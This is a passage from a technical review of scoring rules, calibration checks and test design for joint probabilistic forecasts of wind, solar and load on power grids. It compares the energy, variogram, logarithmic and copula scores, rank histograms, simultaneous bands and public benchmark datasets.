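LogS(*F*, **y**) = −log *f*(**y**),

where *f* is the joint probability density of the forecast. A forecast scores well if it gave a high density to what happened. The score is strictly proper, and it separates the dependence from the marginals exactly. Sklar's theorem implies that

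−log *f*(**y**) = −Σ log *f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) − log *c*(*u*₁, …, *u*_d),

where *f*ᵢ is the density at one site and hour, *u*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the position of the outcome in that marginal forecast, and *c* is the density of the copula. If two forecasts have the same marginals, their scores can differ only in the last term.

The density *f* can be hard to obtain. A Gaussian process or a normalising flow provides one, but a weather ensemble or a GAN provides only scenarios, and estimating a density from scenarios works poorly when there are many sites and hours. An ordinary density also can't assign positive probability to a single value, which is a problem because wind and solar farms often produce exactly zero or exactly their maximum output.

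The logarithmic score also penalises a forecast heavily for giving the outcome too little density, even if most of the probability was close by, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. One such hour can outweigh hundreds of good ones. The CRPS and the energy score give credit for probability placed near the outcome.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean **μ** and covariance matrix **Σ**:

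DSS(*F*, **y**) = log det **Σ** + (**y** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**y** − **μ**).

For a normal distribution, it ranks forecasts exactly as the logarithmic score does. It is still proper for other distributions, but it depends only on means, variances and correlations. Pair 1 and Pair 2 tie on this score too.

The evaluator can estimate **μ** and **Σ** from scenarios, but the estimated **Σ** has an inverse only if there are more scenarios than values per scenario. Zhang and colleagues drew 200 solar scenarios for the MISO region, each with 18,048 values. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is therefore practical for a few zones, but not for hundreds of plants over two days.

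The table lists all these scores for the two-site example, including those for a third forecast that gives each site an even chance of 0 or 1 MW, independently of the other. The outcomes are discrete, so the logarithmic score uses probabilities instead of densities.

| When the outcome is (0, 0) | Forecast A | Independent sites | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each site (MW) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
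| Energy score (MW) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.69 | 1.39 | Infinite |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | Undefined | −0.77 | Undefined |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score fails for Forecasts A and B because one site's output determines the other's, which leaves the covariance matrix without an inverse.

### Copula scores

A copula score judges the dependence alone. The evaluator converts each actual value to its position *u*ᵢ in the distribution for that site and hour, converts the scenarios to ranks in the same way, and applies a joint score to the results. With the energy score, this gives

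CES(*F*, **y**) = ES(*C*, **u**)/√*d*,

apart from a constant, where *C* is the forecast's copula. Florian Ziel and Kevin Berk proposed this score in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. They also multiplied it by the average CRPS to get a single score for the marginals and the dependence together.

The combined score is strictly proper for continuous quantities, but only if the evaluator knows the true marginal distributions, which are unknown in practice. The evaluator can use the forecast's own marginals instead, but if these are too wide, the outcomes cluster near the middle of them, every *u*ᵢ is close to 0.5, and the wrong forecast can get a better copula score than the true one.

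Ziel and Berk therefore rank each site's *u*ᵢ values over the whole test period, which forces them to spread evenly between 0 and 1. This removes a fault that is the same all year, but a seasonal bias shared by several farms remains and still looks like dependence between them, as it does when fitting a Gaussian copula.

### Why the energy score changes so little

The energy score is strictly proper, so the true forecast has the lowest expected score, but a wrong forecast's score may be only slightly higher. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, measured this gap for two quantities with a bivariate normal distribution. If the quantities are perfectly correlated but the forecaster treats them as independent, the expected score is 7.4% higher than for a perfect forecast. The increase from assuming independence is no larger at any other true correlation. When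 the true correlation is 0.8, assuming independence raises the expected score by less than 4%, and forecasting a correlation of 0.4 raises it by less than 2%.

Errors in the mean or the variance changed the score far more than errors in the correlation did. Pinson and Tastu also found that the penalty rises more steeply when the forecast correlation is too high than when it is too low. A forecaster who is unsure of the true correlation therefore has little incentive to move away from independence.

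The reason for the small gap is that dependence enters the energy score only through the square root in the distance. The average *squared* distance from a scenario to the outcome is

E‖**X** − **y**‖² = Σ E(*X*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

which is a sum over separate sites and hours and doesn't involve dependence at all. In the two-site example, the squared distances are 0 and 2 for Forecast A and always 1 for Forecast B, so both have an average of 1. They score differently only because the average of 0 and √2 is less than 1.

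With many moderately correlated sites, most scenarios are at nearly the same distance from the outcome, so taking the square root makes hardly any difference. In the earlier example of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.2, assuming independence makes the expected energy score only about 0.3% worse, while it makes the CRPS of the total 23% worse.

The highest possible penalty for assuming independence grows with the number of quantities, from 7.4% for two to just under 15% for several hundred. But the penalty reaches this limit when all the quantities are perfectly correlated, and Pinson and Tastu expected it to be much smaller in practice. They also reported that scoring one year of hourly wind forecasts, each with 645 values and only 10 scenarios, took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores. Estimating the score from so few scenarios makes it noisy, and the noise can easily hide a difference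 of 1% or 2%.

### The dispute over percentages

After Pinson and Tastu's report, other researchers described the energy score as weak at detecting wrong dependence. Ziel and Berk argue that these researchers relied on the wrong measure, the percentage change in the score, which is a poor guide to whether a test can detect an error. For example, adding 100 to every energy score would make all the percentage differences tiny without changing which forecast is better or how sure anyone could be about it. Detection depends on the size of the difference compared with its random variation from case to case.

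The usual way to measure this is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each of *N* test cases, the evaluator subtracts one forecast's score from the other's. If the average difference is Δ̄ and the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the test statistic is

DM = Δ̄/(*s*/√*N*)

when the cases are independent. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 test cases and 16,384 scenarios per forecast. The percentage differences in the energy score were as small as before. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score was only 5% worse than for a perfect forecast, compared with about 25% for the variogram score and 175% for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. But the three scores' test statistics were much closer together. When the true correlation was 0, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more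 for forecast correlations of 0.4 and above. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data perfectly, also reached that level at 0.4, and the variogram score reached it at 0.6.

Another of their experiments modelled a household that takes one shower each morning, at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so electricity demand jumps in exactly one of the three hours. One of the seven wrong forecasts gave the right distribution for each hour but treated the jumps as independent, so it predicted no shower on about 30% of mornings and three showers on about 4%. Another was a normal distribution with the right means and covariances. With 32 test cases, the energy score separated the true forecast from all seven wrong ones, but the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores did not.

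Ziel and Berk are right about percentages, but their results depend on having many test cases and very many scenarios. The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, so a value of 4 from 512 cases corresponds to about 1 from 30 cases. With 30 cases, the statistic for the energy score would reach 1.64, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, only about a quarter of the time.

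The number of scenarios can matter just as much. In the earlier example of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.2, the energy score, if computed exactly, has roughly an 80% chance of rejecting the forecast that assumes independence with 30 independent test cases. With 100 scenarios per forecast, random error in the estimated scores lowers that chance to roughly 20%. In the shower experiment, which had only three hours, the energy score's test results needed about 1,000 scenarios to stabilize for some of the wrong forecasts, and even 16,384 may have been too few for others. The variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32 scenarios.

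### Nineteen kinds of error

The most systematic comparison comes from Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They measured each score's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects an error that is really there. They drew outcomes from a known distribution, scored both a correct and a faulty forecast on each outcome, and repeated this 1,000 times to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the difference. For *n* test cases and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the power is then approximately

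Φ(√*n* μ/σ − 1.64),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

Of the 19 kinds of error, 11 affected the marginal distributions, such as a wrong mean, spread or skewness. Six affected the correlations. In the last two, the forecast had one peak too many or too few. The five scores were the logarithmic score (called the negative log-likelihood in the paper), the CRPS averaged over all variables, and the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores.

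The logarithmic score was the benchmark, because Neyman and Pearson proved that no test separates two known distributions better than one based on their likelihoods. Marcotte and colleagues set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score detected it 80% of the time, and they reported results for 30 test cases.

The CRPS and the energy score detected a wrong mean as well as the logarithmic score did when there were at most 32 variables and at least 1,024 scenarios. With fewer scenarios than variables, their statistical power fell below 20%, and reaching 80% would have taken about 300 test cases. The variogram score's power stayed below 20% regardless of the number of scenarios.

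No score reliably detected missing correlations:

- The CRPS can't detect them at all.
- The energy score reached 50% power only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 scenarios.
- The variogram score's power was similar overall, but it depended less on the number of scenarios.
- The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached 80% in one small region, with 32 variables and 16,384 scenarios. The data there were normal, which suits it.

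To match the logarithmic score, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of test cases.

Errors in the shape of the distribution were even harder to detect. When the forecast left out skewness, the CRPS had a power of about 20% at best, and the energy score's power was close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. All the alternatives to the logarithmic score did badly when the forecast had the wrong number of peaks. On the other errors, the variogram score tended to do well where the CRPS and energy score did badly, and vice versa.

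These results concern subtle errors. If all the variables are normal and every pair has the same correlation, the logarithmic score reaches 80% power at a correlation of about 0.12 with 32 variables and about 0.04 with 128, so the tests with more variables used weaker correlations. The energy score failed to detect when a forecast omitted a correlation of 0.04, but it might still detect missing dependence in a forecast for a large solar fleet. In one fleet of 751 sites, an average correlation of 0.12 was enough to explain intervals nearly ten times as wide as they would be if the sites were independent.

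Still, the benchmark gives good reason for caution about common practice. The researchers found that studies often tested new models on a solar dataset with 3,288 values per forecast, 7 test cases and between 100 and 1,000 scenarios. Under these conditions, a tie on the energy score is weak evidence that two models represent dependence equally well.

### A test with solar profits

Marcotte and colleagues also tested whether the scores detect errors that cost money. Nobody knows the true distribution of solar output, so they fitted a copula-based neural network called TACTiS to solar data and treated the fitted distribution as the truth. An imaginary company with a fleet of solar plants decides a day ahead which plants to keep on, up to 50, and how much energy to sell in each period. It earns 1 for each unit it sells and pays a penalty of 10 for each unit it fails to deliver.

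The company plans with one of three faulty forecasts. The first has the right marginals but no correlations. The second multiplies every value by 1.05, and the third adds 0.05 to every value, when the average value is about 3. The table shows how much profit each fault costs and how often each score detects it with 30 test cases, 100 scenarios and 9,864 values per forecast.

| Fault | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
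|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlations | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Every value 5% too high | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The logarithmic score detected all three faults every time. The CRPS missed the broken correlations completely, since its 5% detection rate equals the rate of false alarms. The variogram score instead missed the added constant completely, because it cannot detect a bias shared by all values. The energy score usually missed the constant too, even though this fault cost the most.

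The CRPS was probably good at detecting the added constant partly because solar output is zero at night, so a forecast that is always slightly above zero then is easy to reject when each hour is scored separately. The energy score combines all the hours into one distance, which depends mainly on the much larger errors around midday.

The energy and variogram scores detected the missing correlations here with far fewer scenarios than values, although they had struggled to do so in the benchmark. Marcotte and colleagues suggest that this task was easier because they could not tune the strength of the correlations in the fitted solar distribution. They got similar results on two more datasets. The profit losses come from an imaginary company and a fitted distribution, so they show only that these faults can matter to a decision, not what they would cost a real operator.

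### Removing the correlations from a weather forecast

A more recent experiment shows how differently the logarithmic and energy scores can respond to the same change. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) trained a small neural network on readings from 96 South Korean weather stations. For each station, it predicts a joint normal distribution of temperature, wind speed, humidity, station pressure and sea-level pressure, from 1 to 48 hours ahead. They then set the correlations to zero and kept the marginal forecasts unchanged, so any change in the scores came from the dependence alone.

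Without correlations, the forecast's logarithmic score was worse by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, while its energy score was worse by less than 1%. The change in the logarithmic score means that the forecast without correlations typically gave the actual weather between a tenth and a hundredth of the density that the original gave it.

The change, though less than 1%, mattered for predicting the difference between station pressure and sea-level pressure. The two pressures move almost exactly together, so their difference is nearly certain. Leaving out the correlations made the predicted standard deviation of this difference 9 times as large at one hour ahead and 32 times as large at 48 hours, which would have made the forecast useless to anyone who needed the difference.

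The correlations hardly mattered for other uses. Yi and Seo also scored the probability of a rare combination of heat and dry air, which occurred about 0.5% of the time. Replacing the learned correlations changed that score by between −4.2% and +0.7%, where a negative value means the replacement did better. A large gain in the logarithmic score therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts of the event a user cares about.

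These correlations are between variables at one station, not between sites. Few grid quantities are as closely linked as two measures of pressure. The nearest equivalent on a grid is probably the difference between the outputs of two neighbouring wind farms, or between net load in one five-minute interval and the next.

### Scores for chosen totals and differences

The pressure example gives another reason to score the totals and differences that matter to a user. For each one, the evaluator picks weights **a**, such as +1 in the north and −1 in the south, and calculates the CRPS of the weighted sum **a**ᵀ**X** against its actual value, **a**ᵀ**y**.

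Mathematicians call such a weighted sum a projection. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* treats it as one case of a general method, which transforms the scenarios and the outcome in the same way and then applies a proper score. The resulting score is always proper, and so is a weighted sum of several such scores.

Projections also explain why the energy score responds so weakly to a small correlation shared by many sites. Apart from a constant factor, the energy score *is* the CRPS of a projection, averaged over every possible direction:

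ES(*F*, **y**) = *k* × the average of CRPS(**a**ᵀ**X**, **a**ᵀ**y**) over all **a** of length 1,

where *k* depends only on the number of values. With 100 sites, nearly all directions mix positive and negative weights, so an error that all the sites share mostly cancels out. The regional total, where it doesn't cancel, is just one direction among infinitely many.

Waghmare and Ziegel show that, among scores built from average distances in this way, energy scores are the only ones that treat all directions alike and keep the same ranking of forecasts when the data are shifted or expressed in different units. Treating all directions alike suits a general-purpose score, but an operator with one congested line and one reserve requirement cares more about some directions than others.

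Choosing the direction makes the test more sensitive. When the forecaster mistakes Pair 1 for Pair 2, the expected CRPS of the total rises by 12%, from 17 to 19 MW, while the expected energy score rises by 6%. But a supplier who knows which directions the evaluator has chosen can concentrate on those and neglect the rest.

Evaluators can also focus a score on particular outcomes. One method that Waghmare and Ziegel describe applies the same function to the scenarios and the outcome before scoring them. For example, an evaluator interested in calm weather could replace every output above 20 MW with 20 MW, so that differences between high outputs no longer count. This keeps the score proper, whereas scoring only the days that turned out calm does not, because it rewards forecasters who always predict calm.

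Even these scores can miss errors in the probabilities of extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution of a single quantity, another distribution has almost the same expected score but a different tail. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a forecast gives the right probability for a shortfall that happens once in decades, and the same must be true for forecasts of a regional total.

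### Which scores to report together

With unlimited test cases and scenarios, the energy score alone would be enough to identify the true joint forecast. Real tests have too few of both, and every forecast in them is wrong in some way, so evaluators of grid forecasts should report at least four results:

- **CRPS at each site**, divided by capacity. It detects bias and wrong spread, including the shared bias that the variogram score misses.
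- **The energy score**, with the number of scenarios and a significance test of the difference between forecasts. A percentage alone is easy to misread.
- **The variogram score**, with most of the weight on pairs that matter to operation, such as farms at either end of a congested line or neighbouring hours in the evening ramp. It detects wrong dependence with relatively few scenarios.
- **The CRPS of the totals and differences that decisions depend on**, chosen before the test begins.

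If every competing model provides a joint density, the evaluator should add the logarithmic score, which had the highest power in Marcotte and colleagues' tests. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is a reasonable substitute when there are only a few zones and their errors are roughly normal. Errors in the marginals can distort copula scores, so these scores are more useful for diagnosing a forecast's faults than for ranking forecasts.

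Comparing these scores helps to locate a fault. If two forecasts have the same CRPS at every site but different variogram scores, they differ in the dependence between sites. If their variogram scores match but one has a worse CRPS at every site, the first thing to check is a bias shared across sites. If only the CRPS of the regional total differs clearly, one forecast may be missing a weak correlation spread across many sites.

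## Checking joint calibration and designing a fair test

A score can show that one forecast is better than another without showing what is wrong with either. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team had the best daytime score for forecasting British wind and solar output, even though its forecasts were substantially biased. Forecasters need separate calibration checks to find such faults, and for a joint forecast those checks must also cover the dependence.

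### Multivariate rank histograms

A rank histogram for several sites works like one for a single site, with an extra step to put the outcome and the scenarios in order:

1. Choose a reduction, which is a formula that turns a value for every site and hour into one number.
2. Apply it to each scenario and to the outcome.
3. Find the outcome's rank among the scenarios, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat for every test day and plot how often each rank occurs. If the joint forecast is calibrated, the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

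Suppose the forecast for farms A and B has one farm's output rising as the other's falls, with four scenarios of 20 and 80 MW, 40 and 60, 60 and 40, and 80 and 20. The farms actually produce 70 and 75 MW. At each farm the outcome ranks fourth out of five, which is unremarkable. But the total is 145 MW, and every scenario totals 100 MW, so the outcome's total ranks highest. The gap between the farms is 5 MW, while the scenarios have gaps of 20 or 60 MW, so the outcome's gap ranks lowest. One day can't prove that the forecast is miscalibrated, but if the farms really rise and fall together, the total will keep landing above or below all the scenarios, which produces a U-shaped rank histogram, and the gap will nearly always rank lowest.

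Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that almost any reduction is valid, so forecasters can choose reductions suited to their own questions. A flat histogram is then evidence of calibration for that reduction only. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) accordingly defines calibration with respect to a chosen reduction.

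The table gives the typical shapes for four reductions. It draws on simulations by Allen and colleagues and by Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*.

| Reduction | Forecast correlation too weak | Forecast correlation too strong | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ranks at each site | U shape | Hump | Wrong spread at the sites can give the same shapes |
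| Band depth (how central the values are among the scenarios) | U shape | Hump | Can't separate forecasts that are too high from ones that are too low |
| Similarity of neighbouring values, relative to their overall spread | Too many high ranks | Too many low ranks | Misses bias and wrong spread |
| Energy score | Too many high ranks | Too many high ranks | Nearly the same shape for every fault |

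Narrow site forecasts and missing correlation can both produce a U-shaped histogram, so it makes sense to check each site first. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues did the equivalent for lead times, using temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport at 12 lead times from 6 to 72 hours on 823 days. They corrected the forecasts until each lead time was nearly calibrated, then linked the lead times in three ways. Drawing the errors independently gave a clear U shape in the histogram of average ranks. Reordering the values to match the original weather ensemble was much better, although the outcomes were still too extreme. Drawing errors with the covariances of recent forecast errors gave a nearly flat histogram. Separate histograms for each lead time could not have shown these differences.

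A badly wrong forecast can look calibrated if the reduction is poorly chosen. In another of their simulations, the forecast correlation was too strong at some time gaps and too weak at others. These errors cancelled in the average ranks, so the histogram was flat, but band depth revealed the problem. An older reduction counts the scenarios that are no higher than the outcome at every site. With many sites, hardly any scenario meets that condition, so most ranks come from random tie-breaking. With 15 values per forecast, the histogram looked almost flat even though the forecasts had half the correct spread.

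Faults can also cancel over time, for example if correlations are too strong in winter and too weak in summer. To detect this, Allen and colleagues suggest keeping a running total that starts at 1. Each day, the checker uses past ranks to estimate each rank's probability, then multiplies the total by the estimate for the rank that occurred, divided by its probability under a flat histogram. With 19 scenarios there are 20 possible ranks, each with a probability of 5% under a flat histogram. If the estimate for the top rank is 10% and the outcome lands there, the total doubles. A total of 20 or more is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level, and the checker can look every day without raising the false-alarm rate. Each day's estimate must use only what was known by then, and the test is more complicated for forecasts several days ahead because they overlap.

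### Bands for a whole day

An operator planning a battery may want a band that contains net load throughout the day, and hourly intervals don't provide one. If 24 hourly 90% intervals are calibrated and the hours are independent, all 24 contain net load on only 8% of days (0.9²⁴). If the errors rise and fall in perfect step, all 24 do so on 90% of days. For independent hours, a band that contains the whole day 90% of the time needs hourly coverage of 99.6%, which makes it about 73% wider than the hourly 90% intervals if the errors are normal.

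A simultaneous band has the right coverage for the whole trajectory. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) describes a simple way to build one from scenarios. For each hour *k*, take the centre *m*ₖ of the scenarios and a measure of their spread, *s*ₖ. For each scenario *x*, find its largest deviation,

*d* = max over *k* of |*x*ₖ − *m*ₖ| / *s*ₖ.

The band is *m*ₖ ± *d*\**s*ₖ, where *d*\* is the 90% quantile of *d* across the scenarios. Suppose the centre *m*ₖ is 50 MW in two consecutive hours and the spread *s*ₖ is 10 MW in the first and 20 MW in the second. A scenario of 65 MW and then 30 MW deviates by 1.5 and 1.0 spreads, so its *d* is the larger value, 1.5. If *d*\* is 2.4, the band runs from 26 to 74 MW in the first hour and from 2 to 98 MW in the second.

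This band contains 90% of the *scenarios* by construction, but the share of outcomes it contains depends on the forecast. The checker therefore has to measure that share on days that were not used to fit the forecast. A forecaster can instead calculate *d* from past forecast errors, as in conformal prediction. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) did this for series of 96 steps, and its 90% bands contained the whole series 88–90% of the time.

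In *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hirsch (2025) checked 95% bands for the 24 hourly prices of the German day-ahead market. The problem has the same form for prices as for power output. The table shows some of the results for the volatile years 2021 to 2023.

| Method | Days with all 24 prices inside the 95% band | Average width (€/MWh) | Average CRPS (€/MWh) |
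|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conformal interval for each hour | 21% | 77 | 21.5 |
| Simple price model, normal errors with correlations | 74% | 175 | 20.5 |
| Flexible hourly distributions, treated as independent | 98% | 522 | 21.1 |
| Flexible hourly distributions with a Gaussian copula | 96% | 463 | 20.3 |
| One joint distribution that varies with market conditions | 95% | 425 | 26.8 |

The first two methods have similar CRPS values but very different coverage of whole days. The 21% coverage is below the 29% that calibrated, independent hourly intervals would give, so the hourly intervals were probably also too narrow. The last method has almost perfect coverage, but this doesn't make up for its weak hourly forecasts, whose CRPS is about 30% worse than that of the simpler models.

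The third method ignored dependence and still came close to the target coverage, but its band was wider, so coverage and width need to be reported together. Coverage also doesn't measure movement inside the band. A scenario that jumps from the top of the band to the bottom every hour counts as a success, so ramps need a separate check.

### Checks on totals, lines, ramps and rare combinations

To check a regional total or the difference between two zones, an evaluator calculates that quantity in every scenario and applies the usual single-site tools, such as coverage and the PIT histogram. The total should come from the site scenarios, because a separate forecast of the total may not be coherent with them. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, warn that forecasts built on weather ensembles are often biased and too narrow, and adding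 them up doesn't correct either fault.

In *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, Pinson and Girard (2012) proposed directly checking forecasts of yes-or-no events such as ramps, because researchers almost always checked wind scenarios one lead time at a time. An event's forecast probability, *p*, is the share of scenarios that contain it. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 30 of 100 scenarios contain a ramp, (*p* − *o*)² is 0.49 if the ramp happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

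Girard and Pinson (2014), in *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, compared three sets of wind scenarios with the same marginal forecasts. One set came from a weather ensemble, and the other two came from Gaussian copulas in which the correlation between neighbouring lead times was 0.37 or 0.87. A rank histogram ruled out the set with the 0.37 correlation but couldn't separate the other two. Girard and Pinson also calculated nine versions of the energy score. The table shows two, one for output and one for the change from each lead time to the next.

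| | Copula, correlation 0.37 | Copula, correlation 0.87 | Weather ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score of output | 1.164 | 1.149 | 1.130 |
| Energy score of changes in output | 0.771 | 0.613 | 0.603 |

The weakly correlated copula was only 1.3% worse than the strongly correlated one on output, which is within sampling error, but 26% worse on changes in output. A ramp here means a swing of at least a given share of capacity within a window, such as half of capacity within 12 hours. The ensemble and the strongly correlated copula were equally good at giving ramps different probabilities in different situations, but their probabilities were not equally well calibrated.

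An hour-by-hour comparison penalizes a forecast twice if it places the right ramp an hour late, just as it does if the forecast puts the wind at the wrong farm. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025), a study of Belgian offshore wind, therefore allows a margin in time and in power when it matches forecast ramps to real ones. The margin should reflect the size of error the operator can cope with. A three-hour margin is lenient for a forecast used to start fast gas plants.

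Low wind with high load is harder to test because it is rare. Suppose the event is daily wind output below its 10% quantile and daily load above its 90% quantile. If the two are independent, it happens on 1% of days, or about 4 days a year. If dependence raises the chance to 3%, it happens on about 11 days a year. One year of data may be too little to detect this difference, because those 11 days could belong to only three or four cold spells.

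Girard and Pinson also warn that one can often find a measure that favours a given method. Operators should therefore write down the events, thresholds and margins before they see any results.

### Designing the comparison

To test whether a model's dependence is useful, the evaluator needs a control that differs from the model only in that dependence. Randomly shuffling one farm's values across scenarios provides this control, as the next table shows for farm B.

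| Scenario | Farm A (MW) | Farm B in the forecast (MW) | Farm B after shuffling (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Farm B has the same four values before and after, so its marginal forecast is unchanged. Any change in a score or a cost must therefore come from the dependence. Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because a model trained on all sites together may also have better marginal forecasts.

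Manoharan used this control to compare dispatch costs, and had the program confirm that the marginal forecasts matched exactly in every test case. The test also included a Gaussian copula with the same marginals, to separate the value of modelling any dependence from the value of modelling the right kind. Before running the test on real data, Manoharan decided how large a gain would count as important.

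When forecasts cover many hours as well as many sites, what to shuffle depends on which dependence is being tested. Shuffling each farm's whole day as one block removes the dependence between farms but keeps each farm's ramps. Shuffling every hour separately removes the ramps as well. Shuffling all the load values together, while leaving wind and solar in place, tests only their link with load.

Shuffling a small set of scenarios leaves some correlation by chance. With 20 scenarios, the leftover correlation between two sites has a standard deviation of 0.23, which is as large as many real correlations between forecast errors. With 200 scenarios, the standard deviation is 0.07. Averaging over several shuffles also reduces the effect of chance. Competing forecasts should have the same number of scenarios, and the evaluator should increase that number until the result stops changing. Manoharan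 tried 20, 50, 100 and 200 scenarios.

The number of test days matters just as much. Marcotte and colleagues found that most joint scores can't reliably detect missing correlations in 30 cases. Rank histograms are also noisy. A year of daily forecasts with 50 scenarios puts about seven outcomes in each of the 51 bars, and chance alone commonly changes a bar's height by more than a third. Merging the ranks into ten wider bars reduces this variation to about a sixth of a bar's height.

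#### Significance when days resemble each other

Consecutive days often have similar weather, so a year of data contains less information than 365 independent days would. If the difference between two forecasts' scores has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and the correlation halves with each further day, a year is equivalent to about 122 independent days. More hours or sites within a day add even less information than more days do. A test of 100 farms over 30 days includes 72,000 hourly outcomes but perhaps half a dozen weather systems.

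Blocked resampling allows for this:

1. Calculate the difference between the two forecasts' scores on each day.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, with repeats allowed, until they fill a period as long as the original. A week is a reasonable block if weather systems pass within a few days.
3. Average the differences over the new period.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate confidence interval.

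If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which forecast is better, but a narrow interval may still show that any difference is too small to matter.

#### Data delays and rare weather

A fair test gives each model only the data it would have had at the time. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that solar measurements arrived about a day late and wind measurements about a week late in the 2024 British competition. A researcher who replays the same months with yesterday's wind output gives the model an advantage no entrant had. The same rule applies to correlations and conformal corrections that the forecaster updates during the test.

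Results for rare weather need their own table, because a yearly average mostly reflects ordinary days. The table should group hours by the *forecast* weather, as Somers did with wind speed, and give the number of separate storms or cold spells in each group as well as the number of hours. If there are only three storms, describing each one is more honest than giving a percentage.

### Public benchmarks and what they leave out

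**GEFCom2014**, the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, covered load, prices, wind and solar in separate tracks. Entrants submitted quantiles and the organisers scored them with the pinball loss, so forecasters had nothing to gain from modelling dependence between sites or hours. Researchers can build joint tests from the wind data, which cover ten Australian farms, but they can't use the competition's rankings as evidence about joint forecasts.

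HEFTCom2024, the British competition, scored forecasts of the combined output of the 1.2 GW Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and about 2.4 GW of solar capacity in the east of England. By 09:20 each day, entrants had to submit nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every half-hour of the next day. The competition ran live from February to May 2024, so entrants could not accidentally use future data. Of the 66 teams that took part, 24 finished.

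Running the competition live exposed problems that would not show up in a cleaned dataset. A cable fault had cut the wind farm's export capacity since January, and the organisers restarted the competition because neither they nor the entrants had been following the public notices about it. On 23 March the farm shut down for seven hours because of negative prices, and no team predicted it.

The competition is a weak test of dependence. Pu and colleagues' team forecast wind and solar separately and combined them by convolution, which treats them as independent, and still came fourth in forecasting. There was little dependence to model, because there were only two components and solar produces nothing at night. The competition also scored each half-hour separately, and quantiles between 10% and 90% don't cover the extremes that determine reserve.

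**PERFORM**, a set of US data from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is the best suited of the three to joint tests. It covers load, wind and solar for the same hours, by zone and for whole systems, so researchers can test net load and the flows between zones. It also has wind and solar data for individual sites, and the solar studies of 1,149 sites used it. But the forecasts cover only one year per system, 2018 for Texas and 2019 for MISO, New York and the Southwest Power Pool, according to NREL's *ARPA-E PERFORM datasets*. One year contains few storms. Because the years differ, researchers also cannot use these forecasts to test whether errors in Texas coincide with errors in the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool.

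The wind and solar "actuals" are simulated, and some of the load data aren't direct measurements either. Bryce and colleagues filled gaps in New York's five-minute load records with a neural network and interpolation, and derived MISO's five-minute values from hourly ones. A test of five-minute net-load ramps in MISO would therefore partly test the method used to derive them.

An operator's own archive avoids most of these limits if it stores every forecast as issued and records when each measurement arrived.

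### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance is the recommended practice on forecasting from the International Energy Agency's wind programme, written mainly for companies choosing a forecast supplier. It recommends that a test should represent the conditions in which the user will rely on the forecast, that differences in its results should be large enough to rule out chance, and that its measures should be relevant to the user's decisions. For an operator who buys reserve for a region, the last recommendation already suggests scoring the regional total and its ramps.

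NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, discusses machine learning in a white paper on real-time operations. Its white papers are informational, and operators don't have to follow them.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the text adopted in 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory notes describe such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. This probably excludes a tool that forecasts wind output for staff who buy reserve. The description is more likely to cover a system that automatically disconnects customers when it predicts an overload. The developer of a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the measures used, but the Act doesn't specify which measures to use, so a developer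 could comply by reporting accuracy one site at a time.

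## Does modelling dependence lower operating costs?

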